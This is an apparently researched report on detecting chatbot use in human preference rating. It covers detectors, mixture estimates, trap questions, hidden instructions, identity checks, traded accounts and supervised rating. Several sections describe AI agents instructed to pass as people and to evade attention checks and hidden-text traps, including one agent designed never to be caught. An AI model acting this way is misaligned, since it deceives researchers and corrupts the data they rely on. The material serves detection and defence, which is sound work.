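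Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate by running it on text from before chatbots were common. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether AI had written each answer to seven surveys, most of them on Mechanical Turk. The average answer in each survey was 14 to 33 words long, close to the length of a rationale. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6.2% of answers in the four surveys from 2021 and 30.6% in the three from 2023 and 2024.

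Zhang and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, so their data do not give a single corrected figure. If GPT-3.5 caught 80% of machine answers, the corrected share would be 33%, and if it caught all of them, 26%. The baseline is also unstable, since the flagged share in the 2021 surveys ranged from 1.2% to 13.9%. With GPT-4 as the detector, the correction fails for one survey. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers on average but only 32% of the answers to a 2023 survey about energy, which implies a negative share of machine text if GPT-4 flags machine answers more often than human ones.

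The baseline should therefore come from the same kind of task. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a further check with a second detector. A free detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, before machine text was expected. The researchers then ran Pangram on all 20,100 pages, and it flagged two, neither among the 1,593. This suggests that nearly all the free detector's flags were errors, not early machine text.

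Old rationales from the same project could serve as a baseline, but people's language has changed since then. Xu and Malkin cite research showing that people now use more of the words that chatbots favour. If the detector now flags honest raters more often than it did in the old rationales, the corrected share will be too high. New rationales from supervised raters would avoid this problem.

### Estimating the share without a detector

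Liang and colleagues also developed a method for estimating how much of a large collection of text, such as a conference's peer reviews, a language model has written or substantially changed. The method treats the collection as a mixture of human and machine writing and looks for the proportion that best explains the words in it. It doesn't classify individual documents.

To illustrate with a single word, suppose "comprehensive" appears in 2% of rationales by unaided raters, 12% of rationales by a model, and 3% of the rationales in a dataset. If the dataset is a mixture of the two kinds, the model's share is (3 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 10%. This is the same correction as before, with the word acting as a very weak detector. With 10,000 rationales, the sampling error in the estimated share would be about three percentage points either way.

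The full method combines the evidence from many words. The researcher first collects human texts and generates machine texts for the same task, and counts how often each word appears in each group. From these frequencies, the researcher calculates P(x), the probability that a person would produce the words in text x, and Q(x), the probability that a model would. If α is the model's share, the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

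Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

The estimate is the value of α that maximizes this sum. A text raises the estimate if its wording is more typical of a model and lowers it if the wording is more typical of people. A text that is equally likely under both has no effect. The method uses no threshold, so it keeps weak evidence that a detector's yes-or-no verdict would discard.

For rationales, P should come from raters known to work unaided, and Q from models given the same guidelines and asked to explain a choice. Formulaic rationales make P and Q similar, so estimating α would need more data. A rationale polished by a chatbot falls between the two, which makes α closer to the share of model-like wording than to the share of raters who used a model. Raters may also use different chatbots or prompts from those used to produce Q.

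Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind for human feedback data. The justifications that HelpSteer raters wrote alongside each preference could provide the data for one. An estimate for one project would not apply to every vendor, but it would be the first direct measurement of model-written text in preference data.

### What a rationale shows about the choice

Even a perfect estimate of how many rationales were written by language models would not give the contamination share, which is about the labels. A rater may choose unaided, or carelessly, and let a chatbot write the explanation, as Xu and Malkin suspect some of their participants did. A rater can also copy a chatbot's verdict and explain it in their own words, so an unflagged rationale does not show that the choice was unaided.

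If models wrote 10% of rationales, the labels beside them could therefore contribute between 0 and 10 percentage points to the contamination share. In the earlier example, in which 55% of people and 85% of a model's verdicts favour answer A, the observed preference would be between 55% and 58%. Labels that raters copied from a model but justified in their own words would add to the contamination share.

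Using a chatbot to help write a rationale can also change the rater's choice. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written rationales sway people's judgments of how plausible an answer is. A rater who asks a chatbot for wording before settling on an answer may read its argument and switch. A developer could reduce this risk by locking the label before the rationale box opens.

For pairs of similar difficulty, a developer could also check whether a rater's choices match a reference model's more often when a detector flags the rationale than when it doesn't. If they don't, the rater probably used a language model only to write the rationales, not to make the choices.

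Deleting every label with a flagged rationale would throw away many human judgments. In the base-rate example, the developer would delete 125 labels, 45 of them with rationales that people wrote themselves. If raters had also made half of the other 80 choices unaided, 85 of the 125 deleted labels, or 68%, would be human judgments. The developer could discard the flagged text and keep the label unless other evidence suggests that a model made the choice.

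## Trap questions and hidden instructions

A developer can also add trap questions to the rating task, choosing ones where it already knows how a careful, unaided person would respond. Raters can answer most of these with a click, so they work in projects that don't collect written rationales. But nearly all the evidence about them comes from surveys, and most of it concerns AI agents that complete a whole task rather than people who ask a chatbot for advice.

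### What each trap can catch

An attention check is either an instruction to give a particular answer, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' here", or a trivial question. A known-answer pair looks like an ordinary rating task, but one answer is plainly better.

Other questions rely on differences between people and models. A reverse shibboleth asks for something that models do easily but few people can do, such as reciting a constitution word for word. Xu and Malkin's questions about dinner guests and a red ball also rely on such differences, since chatbots gave characteristic answers.

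Visual trap questions ask about a picture or video. Some show an ordinary drawing that resembles a famous optical illusion, because some models mistake the drawing for the illusion. Hidden text is an instruction in the page's code that people can't see, such as white text on a white background. If a response follows the instruction, software probably read the page.

| Trap | Careless person | Person who copies the page into a chatbot | AI agent |
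|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Known-answer pair | Often | Only if the model is wrong | Only if the model is wrong |
| Question that people and models answer differently | Sometimes | If they copy the chatbot's answer | Sometimes |
| Visual item | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Hidden text | Rarely | If they copy the hidden text too | Some agents |

A rater who reads the task and privately asks a chatbot which answer is better gets past most trap questions and hidden instructions. They notice the attention check themselves, and if they show the chatbot a photograph of the screen, it never receives the hidden text. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention and instruction checks to catch people who weren't concentrating or had misunderstood.

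### Attention checks and reverse shibboleths

Westwood gave his survey agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model, 20 attention checks from four published papers. The agent attempted each check 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks. The 99.8% figure covers only attention checks, although 404 Media reported it as the rate at which the agent evaded detection. If each of the 300 runs included all 20 checks, a researcher who excluded respondents for a single error would have caught at most 10 runs, or 3.3%.

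The agent also declined 97.7% of reverse-shibboleth requests, varying its wording to suit the person it was imitating. That result is weaker evidence than the 99.8% on attention checks, because Westwood had refined the agent's instructions on reverse-shibboleth questions, but not on attention checks, before finalizing them.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested similar traps on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five of its 12 tests each caught fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of the commercial agents running on short instructions. The five were a multi-part reverse shibboleth, two hidden instructions, a typing record, and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that scores how likely a visitor is to be a bot. Many agents failed even though they were instructed not to reveal superhuman abilities.

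The typing record alone caught all of those agents, but it works only when respondents type their answers. The tests also did worse when a person helped the agent. Together, the five tests flagged 66.7% of human-assisted runs with ChatGPT's Atlas browser, although the researchers think a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

Asking directly about AI use is sometimes enough to detect an agent. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on their drone survey 90 times each. Google's agent refused every time. The other two completed 63 surveys between them and, when asked at the end, reported using AI in 61. These were ordinary commercial products with instructions of about a sentence, and a person who runs agents for money would probably write longer ones.

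### Nine agents on one survey

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent configurations through the same survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. Three configurations used free, downloadable models and free browser software, two combined commercial models with the same free software, and four were closed commercial products. The survey asked respondents to list five words or phrases they associated with artificial intelligence, rate their own trust and expertise, and write a short explanation. Every agent was instructed to pass as a person of a given age and gender and to ignore suspicious embedded text.

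The table shows the share of runs that failed five of the survey's 18 checks.

| Agent | Hidden checkbox | Instruction in a clipped box | Pasting | reCAPTCHA | Illusion picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open configurations | 50–70% | 100% | 0% | 8–30% | 8–43% |
| Two mixed configurations | 80–95% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0–23% |
| Browser Use | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Manus | 58% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
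| Perplexity Comet | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT Agent | 3% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 3% |

No single check caught all nine agents. The open and mixed agents read only the page's code, and in all 200 of their runs they obeyed an instruction in a box too small for a person to see. The closed agents also looked at the rendered page, and none of them obeyed the instruction. Near-white or off-screen instructions caught one run in 360, and instructions to reveal the agent's prompt caught none.

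The illusion picture was a poor test of whether an agent could see, because the open and mixed agents passed it in most of their runs without receiving the image.

Together, the pasting check, reCAPTCHA and the clipped box would have caught all 360 runs. But anyone choosing those three now has already seen the results, and Rilla and colleagues published failure rates only for the agents, not for the 3,242 people who took the same survey on Prolific. They also left out one agent that could not get past an entry check and another that refused to take the survey on ethical grounds, so the nine agents they included were all able and willing to finish it.

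Written answers separated the agents from the people best. To measure this, Rilla and colleagues converted each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and calculated the distance between the average person and the average agent:

D = √( Σ (human mean − agent mean)² / variance )

The sum runs over all 1,024 numbers, whereas a simple measure such as total time has only one, so a difference of one standard deviation gives a distance of 1. The median distance for written answers was 21.1 for open agents, 16.9 for mixed ones and 16.0 for closed ones. These distances are much larger than those for timing, but dividing them by √1,024 = 32 shows that the agents differed from people by only about 0.5 to 0.66 standard deviations on a typical number. The difference is still real, since 40 people picked at random would have a distance of about 5. However, it is a difference between groups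 and doesn't give a false-positive rate or sensitivity for judging one respondent.

The nearest equivalent in a rating project is the written rationale. If an agent judged a whole batch, its rationales might stand out as a group, but the comparison did not cover raters who take only the verdict from a chatbot.

### Pairs with a known answer

Known-answer pairs, often called golden questions, come closest to real rating work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies them for preference data. In its scheme, a company inserts n such pairs, estimates from the answers how committed the rater is, and adds a bonus to the base pay if the estimate passes a test. Because raters adjust their effort to the test, its performance improves with n only at a rate of 1/√(n log n). Standard statistical theory gives a much faster, exponential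 rate when the source of the data does not react to the test.

According to their theory, a golden pair must have a nearly certain right answer, and it must look like the other pairs, or raters will take care only over the pairs they recognise as checks. In an experiment on Prolific, golden pairs revealed raters' behaviour better than instructed attention checks did.

These questions give evidence about a rater's effort, but they are poor at detecting model use. They need pairs with a nearly certain answer, and pairs that are obvious to people are usually obvious to a chatbot too. Liu and colleagues built their set with the help of a reward model, which makes this overlap more likely, since a pair that is clear-cut for one model is probably clear-cut for another.

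Suppose a project includes 20 golden pairs and requires at least 18 correct answers. The accuracy figures in the table are illustrative.

| Rater | Correct on each pair | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 0.02% |
| Judges carefully, without a model | 95% | 92% |
| Copies a chatbot | 99% | 99.9% |
| Judges carefully, but the pairs are matters of taste | 80% | 21% |

A test made of golden pairs removes almost everyone who guesses, but a rater who copies a chatbot is the most likely to pass. A rater who asks a chatbot only about difficult pairs would judge the easy golden pairs without help and also pass.

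A developer short of clear-cut pairs may use pairs on which most people merely agree, as in the last row. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A in each pair and the developer marks B as an error, about four in five careful raters fail the check, because few people side with the majority on at least 18 of the 20 pairs. A rater who copies from a chatbot that reliably picks the majority's answer passes every time.

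Golden pairs could catch copying if the developer chose pairs that people get right and models get wrong. Suppose unaided raters pick the wrong answer on 10% of such pairs and a popular chatbot does so on 90%. Each pair provides about 1.76 nats of evidence against someone who copies every verdict, so four pairs are enough for odds of 1,000 to 1. To catch someone who asks the chatbot about one pair in five, the developer needs about 67 pairs, while the agreement test needs about 1,100 labels on ordinary pairs.

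These pairs are hard to find. Experts would have to confirm that the right answer rests on fact or a clear instruction and that ordinary raters can see that answer. The pairs on which the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study made the same mistake would be a starting point, but the next version of a chatbot may get them right.

### People who fail the traps

Several of the 12 tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* each flagged more than 16% of the people who took the survey in person. Without that comparison group, a researcher could have mistaken people who failed a hard question for bots. Even the best five tests together flagged five of the 211 people, all through the traps rather than the typing record. Three failed the reverse shibboleth. The other two gave the unlikely answer requested by an instruction in transparent text,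 presumably by chance or carelessness, since they could not have seen it.

At that error rate, if 1% of raters delegate the whole task to an agent and the tests catch all of them, about 70% of the raters they flag will be honest.

Some people can perceive hidden text. A screen reader works from the page's code, so it may read out white, transparent or off-screen text as a normal instruction, and a blind rater who follows it will look like a bot. Rilla and colleagues' 2026 survey prevented people from selecting its hidden text by accident, but this would not help screen reader users. Browser settings that change a page's colours can also expose white text, and a curious person who finds an odd instruction may follow it for fun. A developer can mark text so that screen readers skip it, but agents that read the same markings may skip it too.

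In their earlier study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text to mention the word "hazelnut", and 16 participants (1.6%) did. Only two of the 16 had low reCAPTCHA scores. The other 14 may have used agents that reCAPTCHA missed, pasted the page into a chatbot, or read the hidden text themselves. A developer would have to treat these cases very differently, but the planted word doesn't distinguish between them.

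Visual and audio items exclude people who cannot see or hear them. *Initial Attempts to Detect or Screen Out AI Responses Prove Elusive* (2026), from a laboratory that studies eating disorders, lists video tasks and online games among the things that ChatGPT's agent did not do the way people do. A rating project that used them would have to provide an equivalent for blind and deaf raters.

### How long a trap works

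Traps lose their value once the people they are meant to catch know about them. For the in-person study, independent experts built seven agents to take the survey undetected. The six built without knowledge of the tests were caught every time. The seventh agent's designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, and that agent was never caught, though the designer did not try to evade reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23, compared with the $1 that participants earned.

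The researchers conclude that such an agent could not make money, and advise others to vary their tests and keep developing new ones. Their conclusion is less reassuring for rating, where a contractor may spend weeks on one project that uses the same kinds of trap throughout, and earns far more than $1, so learning the traps pays off over many tasks. Uncustomized agents are also cheap. In the 2026 comparison, the commercial services cost $0.04 to $1.81 per survey, and the fully open agents cost only electricity once the computer was paid for.

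Other traps stop working as models improve. Rilla and colleagues report that current models can already solve tests that Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed in 2024 for telling people from bots. Traps that rely on model weaknesses, such as visual illusions, will probably fail first. Hidden text relies on models processing a page differently from people, and reverse shibboleths rely on models knowing too much. Better models don't automatically remove these differences, although better instructions can.

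Traps are therefore a running expense for the developer. If 5% of pairs are golden, a project that buys 10,000 useful labels at $1 each pays about $526 extra for the golden ones, plus the cost of writing and checking replacements. Labels on pairs with hidden instructions should also stay out of the training data, because the instruction may have determined the choice.

### Deceiving raters

Traps work partly because raters can't tell which items they are. Golden pairs involve the least deception, since raters do the same work for the same pay. Hidden instructions are harder to justify. They don't harm raters who never encounter them, but a rater who pastes the page into a permitted translator may get back a corrupted version of the task and be accused of using a language model as a result.

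Developers can tell raters that a project contains checks without saying which items they are. Liu and colleagues' scheme requires this disclosure because raters choose how much effort to make after learning that a bonus depends on the test. Rilla and colleagues warn, however, that prominent warnings and visible checks can lead participants to believe that model use is widespread, and may make them suspicious or self-conscious.

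An accused rater can answer the charge only if they see the trap they failed, but showing it to them may ruin it for future use. Developers have to replace traps regularly anyway, so disclosing one does little harm compared with wrongly removing someone who depends on the work. A developer could also give the rater a fresh set of pairs under supervision, which keeps the trap secret and tests whether the person can do the job.

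## Identity checks and account fraud

A supervised test of a suspected rater is informative only if the person who takes it is the one who normally does the rating. Vendors check who holds each account, usually before any paid work, but these checks don't show who is using the account at a given moment or whether that person is asking a chatbot which answer to choose. Their main use against model-assisted rating is to help vendors stop people removed for using a chatbot from returning under another name.

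### What each step proves

Vendors often hire a specialist company to run the identity check. Mindrift's *Let's get real*, a guide for freelancers on AI projects, and Handshake AI's *Troubleshooting Persona identity verification* both name Persona.

The applicant first photographs a government-issued document, such as a driving licence. Mindrift warns applicants that Persona may reject expired documents, blurry photos and scans. Elle adds in *Persona Identity Verification*, a help page for job applicants, that they must photograph the document live, because the system rejects a picture of a picture. Passing this step shows that someone had a document that looked valid, but not that it was theirs.

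The applicant then takes a selfie to compare with the photo on the document. This step often includes a liveness test, meant to distinguish a living person from a photograph or recording. Mindrift tells applicants to move their head slightly as instructed, and *Account Verification Guidelines*, another platform's help page, tells them to move it gently from side to side. A pass is good evidence that the person on the document, or someone who looks very much like them, was at the camera during the check, but it doesn't show who does the work afterward.

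*Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch's undercover investigation of the trade in AI training accounts, reports that companies like Outlier also link each account to a local phone number, an address and a tax number. Applicants prove they have access to the phone by entering a code sent by text message. The address matters because Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so an account registered in a rich country is worth more.

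Payment details show who receives the money first. Mindrift says verification ensures only the rightful owner can withdraw earnings, but the owner can still pass a share to whoever did the work.

Vendors also collect data about the rater's computer and internet connection. Under the July 2024 version of Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), the company may record the browser, device identifiers and the IP address, a number that identifies the connection. With this data, a vendor can notice several accounts used on one computer, or an account registered in Spain but used from another country. However, two accounts on one computer may belong to two people who live together.

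Some platforms repeat the face check. Prolific describes short scans at intervals, each with a strict time limit. Participants who miss the limit cannot join new studies until they repeat the identity check, the phone verification and the introductory study. Mindrift verifies people only once unless a problem arises with the account.

Repeated scans work against account sharing when the real account holder is not available to take them. The table shows the chance of passing every scan, using illustrative figures for how often each person completes a scan in time.

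| Account holder | Passes one scan | Passes five in a row | Passes ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the account honestly | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Rents it out and stays close to the phone | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| Rents it out and is often unavailable | 70% | 17% | 3% |

Ten scans would stop nearly all account holders who are often unavailable to the person renting their account, but only 40% of those who cooperate closely with that person. The scans would also freeze the accounts of 18% of honest people at least once, so a missed scan justifies another check but doesn't prove fraud.

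Prolific runs the scans only outside studies, so an account holder can pass one and let someone else do the next study. A scan during a rating task would make this harder, but a rater could still pass it with a chatbot open on their phone.

### Duplicate, sold and rented accounts

Someone who opens several accounts can earn more and can undermine any check that compares raters. If a project collects three labels per pair and takes the majority, someone with two of the three accounts can decide the result. Their two labels also count as independent agreement in methods such as Zhang and colleagues' conditioned correlated agreement. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which reproduces extracts from a Business Insider investigation, reports that internal documents show Scale AI struggling for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. The company barred users in some countries from projects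 to reduce cheating.

People also trade verified accounts. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake AI training accounts. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it. The trade is older than chatbots. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Leib Litman's studies of survey fraud between 2018 and 2023 found Facebook posts by people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

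To test this market, one of AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a resident of Spain in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for his address, phone number and photo ID to open an Outlier account in his name. He said he got ten such accounts ready for work every day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier's system asked for the ID, so they did not learn whether the account would have been approved.

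A real resident who cooperates can probably pass every step, since the document, face and phone all belong to the same person. The check stops dealers who have only an invented identity, but those who can recruit or deceive a real person may still get an account.

The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid the seller $100 in two instalments, but he then demanded another $50 and delivered nothing. Some of the advertised accounts may therefore not exist, and the number of adverts is a poor estimate of the number of traded accounts in use.

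The reporters have stronger evidence that account holders pass work to others. Under another alias, they offered 40% of an Outlier account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. They spoke to six people in Kenya, one of whom said the owner of a Canadian account already paid him 50%. Another sent images of work he said he had done on an Italian account. One seller claimed his account paid $35 an hour. At that rate, a worker receiving 40% would earn $14 an hour and the account's owner would keep $21.

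Some of the people who do this work operate in groups. A man who told the reporters that he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and said he didn't know how the company had identified them. Despite the blocks, he was still looking for more accounts to work on. His claims are weak evidence, since he also said he had a job at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, which AlgorithmWatch thought unlikely because Remotasks had left Kenya. If he was telling the truth about the blocked accounts, Outlier's fraud checks work at least some of the time.

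AlgorithmWatch did not investigate whether people working on rented accounts use chatbots, and none of this shows that they do. They do have less reason to avoid chatbots, because they keep only part of the pay and a ban falls on the account holder's name, so they can move to another account. Someone hired through a false claim of expertise may also need more help with difficult answers. However, the man working on the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended, so a worker who wants to keep one has a reason to submit labels that are good or look good.

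### Evidence that identity checks reduce fraud

Platforms that verify identity make strong claims about their own systems. Prolific says that users cannot share, rent or sell accounts. Yet its safeguards include looking for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, which would be unnecessary if sharing were impossible. AlgorithmWatch found people offering Prolific accounts for sale, but its own attempted purchase failed, and an offer does not prove that an account works.

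CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* acknowledges that an AI agent could get past identity checks through a stolen identity or a compromised account, but argues that this is hard to do on a large scale. The company, which supplies survey participants, requires a government ID and a matching selfie on its Connect platform. It reviewed 300 million surveys in a year and confirmed no case of an advanced AI agent completing one, though this count includes only agents that its own system could recognise.

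CloudResearch also says it catches duplicate accounts and people who paste in answers from ChatGPT every day. These cases come from all its platforms, so they don't show how many of the people had passed the ID check on Connect. ID checks cannot detect pasted answers, and companies use other tools for that. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that Prolific's tool for written answers checks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers in the company's own testing.

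Comparisons between platforms are the main outside evidence on identity checks, but they are hard to interpret. For the agent tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, the Association for Psychological Science gives failure rates of 6% on Prolific and 10% on CloudResearch, the two platforms with document and face checks, and 40% on Mechanical Turk. But platforms also differ in pay, applicant screening and how long they have had to remove bad accounts, any of which could explain the gap. The tests were also designed to detect agents, so an unaided person working on a rented account would pass most of them.

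Bradley (2026) says in *The AI agent debate in online research* that panels like Prolific's cost $8.26 for each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold, compared with $74.43 for marketplaces. The figures come from the study that Prolific funded. They reflect every difference between the two kinds of platform, so they don't show how much of the gap in cost comes from identity checks.

A vendor could test whether repeated face checks reduce account sharing by randomly assigning half its new raters to them, then inviting a random sample from each half to a video call about their recent work. Litman's team has already used video interviews to check suspicious survey participants. If someone other than the account holder was working on 5% of accounts without repeated checks and 2% of accounts with them, and the calls exposed every case, the vendor would need to interview about 600 raters from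 each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Refusals would complicate the result because people who rent out their accounts would be the most likely to decline.

### The cost to vendors and raters

Vendors pay for identity checks per person, so the cost per label falls as a rater does more work. At an illustrative $5 per check, the cost would be half a cent per label for a rater who made 1,000 labels and 10 cents for one who left after 50. Ten cents is about a tenth of the $1 that Lambert gives as the starting price of a human preference.

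Identity checks take raters' time and can delay their work. Mindrift says that its process usually takes up to 20 minutes but can take a few days, and raters can't see their tasks until they pass. OneForma's *Identity Verification* describes a manual review that usually takes one or two business days, with up to three attempts. *Account Verification Guidelines* promises an email within 30 days, which is a long wait for someone who needs the income. Some people cannot pass the checks, and others refuse to try.

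Repeated checks take more of raters' time and intrude further on their privacy. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed complaints in four countries about Outlier's treatment of its workers. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, and that the complaints call these checks invasive and repeated without explanation. noyb also objects that Persona may collect location and credit data, according to Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français*. Scale calls the claims unfounded and says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Regulators have not yet decided whether the practices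 are lawful.

### When a vendor loses the documents

Identity checks leave vendors holding documents valuable to thieves. ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a cyberattack linked to LiteLLM, open-source software that many developers use to connect applications to AI services. Nobody has publicly disclosed how many people the breach affected. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen data appears to include identity documents and users' face and voice data.

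The most detailed figures come from a lawsuit, so they are allegations. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, the complaint dates the Mercor intrusion to about 24 March 2026 and cites reports that the attackers took some 3 terabytes of video and identity-verification data, including interview recordings and government identity documents. They also allegedly took 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists computer screenshots among the exposed data, so the monitoring of raters' work added to the harm.

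The breach also disrupted the supply of data to developers. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Meta paused all its work with Mercor while it investigated.

A person can change a stolen password but not their face or date of birth. Thieves can also use stolen documents and face videos to open accounts in someone else's name, so a breach at one vendor could make identity checks at other vendors less reliable.

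How much a thief can steal depends partly on how long a vendor keeps the data. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to keep verification data for up to two years after a person's last interaction with its services. In its *Controller Privacy Policy*, Persona promises to delete facial geometry, the measurements that software takes from a face, once verification is complete, but that promise may not cover copies that a vendor keeps.

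Vendors can also collect less data. The platform in Elle's help page asks for documents only after matching someone with a project or accepting their application, so it holds none for the people it turns away. A vendor that deletes face data immediately exposes less in a breach, but it can't compare a new applicant's face with those of existing raters, which is one of the few ways to catch someone who returns with a different document.

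## Supervised, in-house and expert rating

A rater who has passed every identity check can still consult a chatbot on a phone while working alone. A developer can control where people rate or choose different raters instead of trying to detect this. It can have someone watch the raters work, use its own employees on computers it manages, or pay a panel of qualified professionals such as physicians. Supervision and managed computers make it harder to consult a chatbot. Hiring experts relies on them having less need or desire to use one.

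### Proctored sessions

In an on-site session, raters leave their phones outside and work on the developer's computers, which open only the rating page and approved reference sources. A supervisor checks each rater's identity, so the developer knows who made the ratings. Raters may have used a chatbot beforehand to understand the guidelines, but no chatbot sees the pairs, so the raters make the choices themselves.

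Remote proctoring gives weaker control. The rater turns on a camera, shares their screen and usually works in a locked-down browser. A laptop camera shows the rater's face but not the desk, so the rater can use another device out of view. A second camera pointed at the desk would make this harder, but it would be more intrusive for someone working at home.

The cost of supervision per label depends mostly on how fast people rate. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and watches 15 raters would add $2 to the cost of each rater's hour. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers took 10.4 minutes over each difficult pair, so supervision would add about 35 cents per label. For raters who judge 80 pairs an hour, it would add 2.5 cents. Travel can cost more than the supervisor. Paying each rater for an hour's travel to a four-hour session raises the wage bill by a quarter.

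A developer can supervise a sample of labels to get the baseline from unaided raters that most of the checks in earlier sections need. With 2,000 supervised labels, the developer could estimate the rate at which unaided raters match a reference model, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. In the earlier example, where the pool matches the model on 75% of pairs, the estimated contamination share would be 20%, give or take about six points. The labels should come from many raters, because 2,000 labels from five people would mostly reflect how those five people rate.

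The baseline also depends on people judging the same way when watched. Under supervision, they may read more carefully or choose the answer they think the supervisor would approve of. Xu and Malkin's student volunteers behaved differently from online participants, which is a reason to be cautious. A developer could have the same raters judge similar pairs at home and on site. A higher match rate at home would suggest model use, though less careful reading could also change the rate.

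### A small screened team

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a small team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI. OpenAI's researchers trained the contractors for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

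The researchers chose the team with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement and a score of 6. None of the criteria concerned whether candidates used language models, and ChatGPT would not be released for months. A candidate who took the same test at home today could pass it with a chatbot's help.

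Screening did not make the raters more consistent. The screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired from the same vendors without the test. Ouyang and colleagues were selecting for sensitivity to harmful content, so the lower agreement doesn't mean the test failed. But it gives little reason to expect screening to produce uniform judgments.

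Today, the main advantage of such a team would be close contact with researchers. In the Prolific survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, many people who used a model said they did so when they found the instructions unclear. A rater who can ask a researcher what a guideline means has one less reason to ask a chatbot. Each rater also produces enough work to examine. The training set for InstructGPT's reward model had 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per contractor if they shared the work equally.

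Each member of a small team also has a large influence on the model. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. A contractor who copied one such ranking from a chatbot would contaminate all 36.

### Employees

An employer can block chatbot websites on its own computers, control which programs run and log what people open. Employees usually receive a salary, so they don't earn more by finishing a task sooner, and losing their job would cost them far more than the fee for a label. The computer controls don't cover personal phones, and many employers now supply AI tools for other work, which makes a ban on using them for rating harder to remember and enforce.

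The best-known dataset written by employees is Databricks' Dolly, from 2023. Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, wanted a chatbot that businesses could use freely. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) explains that many open competitors of ChatGPT had been trained on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms forbid using to train a competing model. Databricks therefore had a commercial reason to keep model text out, so it asked its 5,000 employees to write the data and collected about 15,000 examples. These were prompts and responses, not preferences, so Dolly shows how a company organizes the work but not how well employees rate.

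Databricks says in its dataset card, the document that accompanies the data, that it told contributors not to use generative AI and to take nothing from the web except Wikipedia. The card describes no other safeguard against model use. Databricks also kept its guidelines short so that more people would finish, and warns that this may have reduced rigour. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the company vetted the data for quality, but a well-written chatbot answer could pass such a check.

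Databricks' employees also had a reason to rush. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that management had encouraged submissions in a "gamified" way, and a contest that rewards volume gives people a reason to let a chatbot write for them. He put the cost of the examples at millions of dollars, according to ThePrint. If it was $2 million, each example cost about $133, far more than vendors charge for a preference label, although writing an example takes longer than choosing between two.

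Employees also have a stake in the result. Someone comparing their own company's model with a competitor's may recognize it by its style and favour it, even if the page hides the names. Using employees to avoid ratings made with language models can therefore introduce a bias toward the company's own model, which is a problem if the employer wants to know what customers prefer.

### Expert panels and what they cost

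Developers now hire specialists for subjects in which ordinary raters can't tell a right answer from a plausible one. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the science and programming raters, and a company called Translated recruited the raters for other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed experience as software engineers, and the others had to be fluent in the language they rated.

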